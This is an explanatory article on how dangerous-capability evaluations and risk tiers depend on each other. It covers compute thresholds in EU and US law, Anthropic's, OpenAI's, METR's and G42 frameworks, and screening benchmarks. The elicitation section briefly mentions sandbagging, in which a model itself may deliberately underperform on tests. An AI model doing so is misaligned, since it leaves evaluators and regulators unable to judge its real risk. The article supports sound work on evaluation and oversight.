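# Needing evaluations to decide how much evaluation an AI model needs

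## Why a model's risk tier and its testing depend on each other

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies run these evaluations on their most capable models, mostly before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. They want to know what the model could do for a determined attacker. This can be much more than it does for an ordinary user, because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to fulfill them.

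Thorough evaluations take a lot of time and money, so developers and regulators try to test in proportion to the danger. But they learn how dangerous a model is mainly by testing it. A developer who tests a model lightly because it looks weak may never run the test that would have shown otherwise.

### What a thorough evaluation costs

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for CBRN and cyber misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and human uplift trials. An automated test gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its answers. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker would. An uplift trial measures how much the model contributes by comparing how well people do with it against a control group without it.

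Automated tests are the cheapest of these, but running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering problems, now costs thousands of dollars for some models, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply, but newer models are larger and reason for longer, so the cost of testing them has stayed level or risen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, estimates in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that automated comparisons between a new model and older ones take days. Tests of the skills that experts consider bottlenecks to an attack take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. Simulating a whole threat scenario is so demanding that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model.

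In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran one such simulation in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two new models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues caution against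 treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since more practised users, or newer models with better tools, might do better.

Much of the expense of any serious test comes from elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computing time or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which then governed the company's model testing, called for testing versions without safety training and accounting for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Anthropic hoped to finish all this in about a month. If testers do too little elicitation, the score understates what the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. The score can also be low because of sandbagging, in which the developer or the model itself deliberately makes the model underperform.

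Outside testers usually have less time than the developer's own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and deeper access would leave fewer dangerous capabilities undetected.

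Developers therefore ration in-depth evaluations, meaning those with strong elicitation, experts or human trials. Regulators in the European Union have a legal reason to ration them too. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that EU law allows a regulator to demand an evaluation only if it yields real information about the risk, if no lighter test would do equally well, and if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. The burden includes staff time, computing and intrusion into the company's business, and it is heavier for a small company than for a large one. This principle is reasonable, since a rule that put every minor update through an eight-week laboratory trial would be hard to defend. But it requires the regulator to have some idea of the risk before choosing the test.

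### Tiers, thresholds and if-then commitments

Companies organise this rationing with risk tiers. A framework or law assigns a model to a tier, which determines its safeguards and testing. A model moves to a higher tier when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them.

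The scheme dates from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect. The policy credited the underlying idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. A week later the group published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It proposed that a developer should declare what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until the protections improve. METR hoped to win over both people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature, since development would halt only where tests found dangerous capabilities. It added that the evaluations would have to be accurate enough, and it named poor evaluations as one of its worries about the approach.

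Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASL) and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2. A model that moved up to ASL-3 would need stronger protection against theft and misuse, and more involved tests for warning signs of ASL-4.

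A promise of this kind is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a capability threshold, stated safeguards will be in place. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) urged the major companies to make such commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published in September 2024, gave the fullest early explanation. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, had helped METR develop the idea, and he credits the term to an earlier paper, probably that of Bengio and colleagues. In his example, a malicious person has perhaps $50,000, six months and no deep expertise. If a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may release the model only in a form that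 would reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

Frameworks of this type spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which include capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, and a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. A copy of Anthropic's change log at Longterm Wiki describes the February 2026 version of its framework as a comprehensive rewrite.

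All of these commitments have the same weakness. The "if" refers to what a model can do, but nobody can observe that directly, so developers have to rely on test scores.

### How the circle works

The tier sets the depth of testing. The depth of testing sets how much capability the testers measure. The measured capability sets the tier.

Each link appears in published work. For the first, the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip dangerous-capability assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier, and that they accept this early sorting as sufficient evidence of low risk. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest the lightest form of outside access for models that pose low systemic risk. Mougan and colleagues argue that the latest estimate of a model's risk should determine which evaluations it gets, and they note that the estimate changes as results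 come in. The second link is elicitation. Karnofsky points out that a model that seems to lack a capability may show it with different prompting, fine-tuning, or more tools. The third link is the purpose of a capability threshold, which is to assign a risk tier based on the capabilities a model shows.

Suppose a model's true dangerous capability is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the threshold for the high tier is 70. Low-tier models get a shallow test with little elicitation, on which this model would score 60. High-tier models get a deep test, on which it would score 78. If the developer first places the model in the low tier, the score of 60 keeps it there, but if the developer first places it in the high tier, the score of 78 keeps it there. The final tier therefore depends on the initial placement. The low placement is called a miss, which means that testing places a model below the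 threshold when its true capability is above it.

Repeating the shallow test and averaging the results would not correct the score of 60, because the test falls short by about the same amount each time. The record also looks normal to people inside the company, since every score agrees with the tier.

This problem does not affect every model. Suppose, for simplicity, that a shallow test always gives scores 20 points too low and a deep test gives scores 2 points too low. Four models would then fare as follows.

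| True capability | Shallow test | Deep test | Final tier (threshold 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 63 | Low, correctly |
| 71 | 51 | 69 | Low, wrongly |
| 80 | 60 | 78 | Whichever it started in |
| 95 | 75 | 93 | High, correctly |

The starting tier matters only for a model that would score at least 70 on the deep test but below 70 on the shallow one, which means its true capability C is in the range 72 ≤ C < 90. The range is 18 points wide, the difference between the two tests' shortfalls. If better elicitation cut the shallow test's shortfall from 20 points to 5, the range would shrink to 72 ≤ C < 75. No developer can define the range this precisely in practice, because shortfalls differ from model to model and tests can also overstate capability, for instance when a model has memorised similar problems.

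A test's sensitivity is the share of models above the threshold that it flags. In the same table, sensitivity is one in three for the shallow test and two in three for the deep one. A test's specificity is the share of models below the threshold that it clears, and both tests clear the only such model.

A developer can compensate for a known shortfall by setting an alert threshold below the capability threshold and starting closer testing or precautions when a model's score reaches it. With an alert threshold of 55, the model that scored 60 would have gone on to the deep test. Anthropic built in such a margin in 2023, expressed in effective compute, which converts a gain in test performance into the extra training compute that would have produced it. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed to have its tests trigger a factor of six below the real danger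 level. But to choose a good margin, a developer must know how far the less thorough test falls short, which it learns by running deep tests on at least some models.

### A problem of evidence and cost

The model in the example can be placed consistently in either tier, so this is not a logical paradox like "this sentence is false," which has no consistent reading. Only one placement is right, because the model's true capability is 80 whichever tier it is in. Anyone who runs a deep test can discover a mistaken placement.

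Spending more on testing does not remove all the uncertainty, however. The deep test in the example still read 2 points low and would have missed a model at 71. Bengio and colleagues wrote that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably exclude one, and Karnofsky thinks full exclusion will probably never be possible. So a rule-out (an evidence-backed finding that a model is below a capability threshold) is a matter of confidence and depends on how hard the testers tried.

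A developer or regulator can break the circular dependency between risk tier and testing in four ways, and Anthropic's 2025 policy included a version of each. It can use a trigger for mandatory testing that can be established without a danger test, such as the model's training compute or the time since its last full evaluation. It can use a screening evaluation, which needs few resources and is usually automated, to decide which models need in-depth evaluation. It can assume that a model belongs in the higher tier until testers have ruled that out. Or it can test the model again after release, as elicitation methods improve, and change its tier if the first placement was wrong.

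## Triggers that start testing before any danger is measured

Laws and company frameworks mostly trigger testing based on how much compute went into training the model, how much time has passed since the last tests, and how closely the model resembles one the developer has already tested. Compute and time are easy to establish but only loosely related to danger. Similarity to a tested model is more closely related to danger, but developers usually establish it by running tests.

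### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, usually called floating-point operations, that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lists one method based on the hardware and another based on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity in use. For an ordinary language model, engineers approximate the architecture-based count as

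C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations.

That model would fall just below the main legal threshold in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the relevant article of the EU AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds, even if nobody has shown that the model can do anything dangerous.

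A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. That argument has to rest largely on evidence about what the model can do, so the provider needs test results to be exempted from the duty to test. Evidence about capabilities also matters for a model below the compute threshold, which is classed as posing systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*, begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The Commission can designate a small but dangerous model, but only after somebody notices it.

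According to a recital to the Act, the count includes synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and any other work meant to improve the model before deployment, as well as the first long training run. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also leaves out changes that are cheap and dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with openly downloadable weights, for less than $200 of compute.

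California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute, so the trigger can apply before there is a model to test. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law lets developers decide which tests to run and how thorough they should be. It does not let the state designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model, although the California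 Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, instead counted a model as frontier if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The drafters had recognized that a distilled model can inherit much of the larger model's ability with far less compute.

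### Why training compute tracks danger less closely over time

Legislators chose compute because larger training runs had, on the whole, produced more capable models. The relation between the two keeps changing, however. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and 28 months had passed by December 2026. If the trend continued, the compute needed for a given ability fell over that time by a factor of

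2^(28/8) ≈ 11.3

Matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024 would then take about 9 × 10^23, far below the EU's line. The figure would be 2.5 × 10^24 at the slow end of the range and about 2 × 10^23 at the fast end. The estimate is for how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may progress faster or slower. But even at the slow end, a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind would fall outside the presumption.

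Reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 through reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining. The total is roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models on the market. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months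 earlier, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training.

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to train several smaller models. The one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. The EU's count covers some of the computing behind such a model because it includes synthetic data generation, but it can't measure the ability of the model that generated the data.

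Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. A model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best, can do things that it fails to do in a single quick answer. Developers and customers can both add this computing long after the training total is final. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as reasons the EU's threshold might fail to pick out the right models.

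The threshold also covers a growing number of unexceptional models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice complained about this in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, on the understanding that systemic risk means risk specific to the most advanced models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, and explore thresholds based on capabilities.

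Addressing the two complaints would require moving the threshold in opposite directions. It has to rise as training runs grow if its purpose is to pick out the few most advanced models of the day, but it has to fall if its purpose is to catch every model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, because that ability takes less compute to produce each year. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

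*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the main defence of compute. They argue that it is measurable, cheap to check, hard to get round without giving up capability, and known before a model exists. Outsiders can also partly verify it from chips and electricity. They propose it only as a first filter to select models for a closer look, and warn against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Toh and Jain reach a similar position two years later. They rank compute below benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations in accuracy, and say that it should set "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that high compute can put a model in a higher tier but low compute alone should never keep it in a lower one.

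This defence works only for models above the compute threshold, where a false alarm leads to some extra testing that corrects the mistake. The threshold misses any dangerous model below it, and efficiency gains and distillation keep adding capable models to that group. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but require more testing. The European Commission uses 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, so a systemic-risk threshold anywhere near that would bring in a great many harmless models.

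### Tonnage and toxicity testing

The EU's main chemicals law, known as REACH, has used a trigger of this kind since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The standard requirements include a 28-day study of repeated doses in animals at 10 tonnes and a 90-day study at 100 tonnes. At 1,000 tonnes, the authorities may require a study of whether the substance causes cancer. The company knows its tonnage from its accounts before any animal testing is done.

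Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, on the assumption that people are likely to come into contact with more of a substance if companies make more of it. It doesn't measure toxicity, so a potent toxin produced at 900 kilograms a year needs no registration under the general rule. REACH partly compensates by requiring more data on some low-volume substances that show signs of danger. For many older substances between one and 10 tonnes a year, a company must provide results from the full set of basic tests if computer predictions or other evidence suggest that the substance is likely to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. The same requirement applies if the substance has widespread uses and is likely to be hazardous in other ways. A company may also fill a gap in its data with results from a chemically similar substance, if it can justify the comparison.

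AI law has close counterparts to all of this, in the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold and in the lighter treatment of models that resemble a safe one. But tonnage is a more stable measure than compute, because a tonne of benzene is equally toxic every year, while 10^25 operations produce more capability each year. A compute threshold therefore needs regular revision to keep representing the same level of capability. Compute is also a proxy for the hazard itself, whereas the number of people who use a model, the closest equivalent to tonnage, plays little part in the main legal triggers.

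### Time since the last tests

A fixed schedule is even simpler to check than compute. It also covers improvements made without a new training run, such as better prompting or new tools. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its latest round had finished three days late and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the three-month cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

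Choosing how often to test involves a trade-off. A test that staff rush to meet a deadline is more likely to understate what a model can do, but the right interval depends on how fast models are improving, which nobody knows in advance. Six months might bring only a small improvement in prompting, or it might bring a new training method that changes what a model can do.

The EU's code sets the same interval, requiring providers to send the regulator an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. No update is due if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed. The code also asks providers to run light tests at trigger points they define themselves, based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used when the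 model runs, or new tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the code and with California's law, names two such points, the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have changed materially. Such a reason would normally come from tests or from monitoring the model in use.

### The "notably more capable" rule

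Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, used both elapsed time and similarity to an earlier model to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. The rule dated from October 2024. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it did markedly better on automated tests in risky subjects, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment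 at their discretion. Otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary."

Developers work out effective compute from test performance, not from computer records of how many operations were run. To find K, the factor by which effective compute has grown, a developer has to test both models and compare their scores with a curve that relates scores to training compute.

Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score on such a test. Then a gain of G points corresponds to

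K = 10^(G/10)

and the fourfold threshold lies at a gain of about 6 points. A new model that is really 7 points better has five times the effective compute, and should get a comprehensive assessment. If the preliminary test misses 2 of those points, the gain appears to be 5 points, K comes out at about 3.2, and the model gets no further testing. So the circle returns, in a milder form. A shallow test that falls short by the same amount for both models does no harm, because the shortfall disappears when the developer subtracts one score from the other. An error arises when the shortfall grows from one model to the next, for example because the new model needs tools that the old one couldn't have used anyway.

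Measured effective compute also depends on the choice of tasks. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining on a weighted mixture of data from subjects such as coding and science. If questions about viruses made up a tenth of such a mixture, a jump of 20 points on them would raise the overall score by only 2 points, equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a developer that measured only the pretrained model would have to rely on the six-month trigger to catch the resulting improvements. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

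### What a new model is compared with

The effect of such a rule depends heavily on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose a developer has tested model A thoroughly and then releases B, C and D, each with 3.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Its rule is to test a model in depth only if the increase is at least fourfold.

| Model | Total increase since A | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the last thoroughly tested model |
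|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.5 times | 3.5: no test | 3.5 over A: no test |
| C | 12.25 times | 3.5: no test | 12.25 over A: test |
| D | about 43 times | 3.5: no test | 3.5 over C: no test |

If the developer compares each model with its immediate predecessor, the rule never triggers a test, even though D has about 43 times the effective compute of the last thoroughly tested model. Ten increases of the same size would bring the total to about 276,000 times. If the developer instead compares each model with the last thoroughly tested one, C gets a test, and D is then compared with C. Under this rule, every model with at least four times the effective compute of the last thoroughly tested one gets a thorough test. Anthropic's 2025 rule used this second, safer comparison.

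Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no such number. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. In addition to its regular risk reports, Anthropic now promises to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model it uses only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that go well beyond those it has already analysed.

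The new wording requires a published analysis, whereas the old wording required a comprehensive assessment with strong elicitation. The new wording leaves Anthropic to judge how large an increase must be to count as significant. It also changes the comparison point, which can now be an earlier model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a risk report, a system card (the document on capabilities and safety tests that accompanies a release) or another public document. The policy doesn't specify how thorough that analysis must have been. If a brief discussion in a system card is enough, the comparison point can move forward with each release, as in the third column of the table. Anthropic could prevent this by using only thoroughly analysed models as comparison points, but the policy doesn't require it to.

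There are arguments for the looser wording. The fourfold rule was less exact than it looked, because K depended on the choice of tasks and on an unsettled method. Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic had dropped the sixfold safety buffer from its first policy because, it said, the science of evaluations couldn't yet support a precise figure. Judgement also lets a company respond to a sudden gain in one dangerous subject that an average would hide. But an outsider could have asked Anthropic for its estimate of K and disputed it, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has misapplied the word "significantly".

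### Models that count as similarly safe

The EU's code sets out when a provider may treat a model as no more dangerous than an earlier one, which it calls a safe reference model. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's page, three conditions must hold for each risk. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, though the provider may disregard small increases that don't materially add to the risk. Third, there must be no other known difference between the models, or other reasonable ground, to expect a material increase in the risk. The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement error.

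A model that qualifies is exempt from fewer requirements than one that qualified under Anthropic's old rule. The provider must still complete a risk assessment before release, though it can reuse earlier work that remains valid. It doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators, update its report every six months, or publish a summary of the report. OpenAI's framework explicitly adopts the exemption from six-monthly updates.

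Outside evaluators are the most likely to discover that a provider's own tests were too weak, and light benchmarks, whose accuracy the next section examines, help decide whether those evaluators see the model. The reference model may also be a weak point. It must normally have gone through the code's full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 is exempt if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could then avoid outside testing because it resembles an older one that never had any. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete all the steps it skipped.

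### GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a company has done. OpenAI's own announcement gave the critics some support, since it reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time.

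When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller justification. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model for which OpenAI had published a system card. This argument from similarity may well have been right. But OpenAI had released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so when GPT-4.1 came out, the public did not yet have the o3 system card that was supposed to make a separate one unnecessary. The lack of a GPT-4.1 system card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the tests, but it meant that outsiders had to take the company's word for the comparison.

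Anthropic gave more detail about Claude Opus 4.1, which it released on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Claude Opus 4. In an addendum to Opus 4's system card, it said Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" under either part of the rule, so the policy required no new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests of dangerous capabilities anyway and published the results. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72.5% to 74.5%, and Opus 4 had recently undergone the full assessment. Anthropic also kept Opus 4.1 under the same stronger ASL-3 safeguards as Opus 4, so misjudging the update would have mattered only if it had pushed the model past the next threshold.

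Both companies made the comparison themselves. For Opus 4.1, an outsider could check that less than six months had passed, but couldn't calculate the increase in effective compute without Anthropic's internal data. For GPT-4.1, an outsider had no similar criterion to check, because OpenAI hadn't defined "frontier model" in a way that would settle whether GPT-4.1 was one.

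## How cheap screening tests stand in for thorough ones

Once something has triggered testing, a developer usually starts with a screening evaluation. This is meant to identify models too weak to be worth testing thoroughly, not to measure danger precisely.

### Why failing an easy test can clear a model

The developer picks an ability that the dangerous task requires, tests for it cheaply, and clears the model if it fails. This reasoning depends on two premises:

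1. Every model capable of the dangerous task has the required ability.
2. Every model with the required ability passes the test.

If both are true, a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task. A pass proves much less, because the task usually requires other abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

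Whether the first premise is true depends on the attacker. A novice trying to grow a virus needs help when a laboratory procedure goes wrong, so a developer might test whether the model can troubleshoot written protocols. A trained virologist can fix the protocol without help but might want advice on altering the virus. A model that fails the protocol test may therefore be of little use to the novice but still be dangerous when the virologist uses it.

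The second premise fails when a model has the ability but still does badly on the test. It may refuse to answer, run out of time, or lack a tool that an attacker would give it. Better elicitation guards against this, but screening evaluations are cheap largely because they skip much of it.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR drafted its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a policy template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. Under it, a developer may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if three conditions are met. The model must score below set limits on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also score below separate limits on cheap benchmarks in three dangerous fields (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI research). Finally, the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological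 data. If any condition is not met, the developer must move on to in-depth evaluation.

METR left the limits blank for each company to fill in but supplied reference scores. The limits in the dangerous fields should be well below the scores of both the human experts and the reference models.

| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | o1 91.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
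| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9% |
| Laboratory protocols, multiple choice | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | BioLP-bench | average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Software vulnerabilities | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

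Suppose a company sets its limits at 45% on ProtocolQA and 15% on BioLP-bench. A model that scores 40% on the first and 18% on the second goes on to in-depth evaluation because it exceeds the second limit, even though it is weaker than GPT-4o on both. This rule would be stricter than necessary if making a weapon required both skills, since lacking either one would then be enough to clear the model. But METR describes simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, so it makes sense not to rely on a single low score. However, each added benchmark also increases the chance of flagging a harmless model.

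In the second stage, the developer looks for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, then tries to show that its model robustly can't do them. "Robustly" means that the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make. That could include fine-tuning it on harmful tasks, connecting it to useful tools, or having several copies work together. The developer writes up the results, and an internal committee and an outside organization decide which capabilities they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can do so.

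The template suggests setting the general limits below the frontier of early 2024. By 2026, even many small models would exceed those limits, so the first stage would clear very little. If a company instead raised the limits each year to keep up with the frontier, it would start clearing models as capable as those it once tested in depth. Making a known pathogen takes much the same skills from year to year, so limits on the dangerous-capability benchmarks shouldn't rise just because leading models have improved.

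### Clearing a model by comparison

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, published a framework in February 2025 with two stages of evaluation. G42 first runs preliminary evaluations, which use public and in-house benchmarks related to a dangerous capability. If these can't rule out the capability, it runs in-depth evaluations, in which it also works to overcome the model's refusals.

G42 can clear a model in the first stage by comparing it with another company's. If G42's model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that has been evaluated and found definitively below the capability threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of relative assessment as a quick way to judge a new model. METR's template also allows it in some cases, based on a comparison of general capabilities.

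With relative assessment, a small company doesn't have to work out which score would signal danger. It needs only a fair comparison with a reference model that somebody has tested thoroughly. But inferring lower danger from a lower score also assumes that the model with more dangerous ability scores higher on the benchmark. This is more likely for two general-purpose chatbots with similar training than for a chatbot and a model trained mainly on biology.

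A fair comparison also requires testing both models under the same conditions. METR's reference score of 57.4% for GPT-4o on ProtocolQA used the most common answer in 32 attempts. A new model that gets only one attempt per question might score 54% and appear weaker, even though it would have scored 60% under GPT-4o's procedure. The BioLP-bench figures in the same template come from single attempts, so a developer has to check the method for each benchmark.

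The supply of safe reference models is also limited. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and companies have since reported dangerous capabilities in other leading models. Those models can't serve as references for the capabilities concerned. A company whose new model is stronger than the best older model known to be safe has nothing to compare it with, and must test it in depth.

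### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI dropped its earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they had not affected its decisions in practice.

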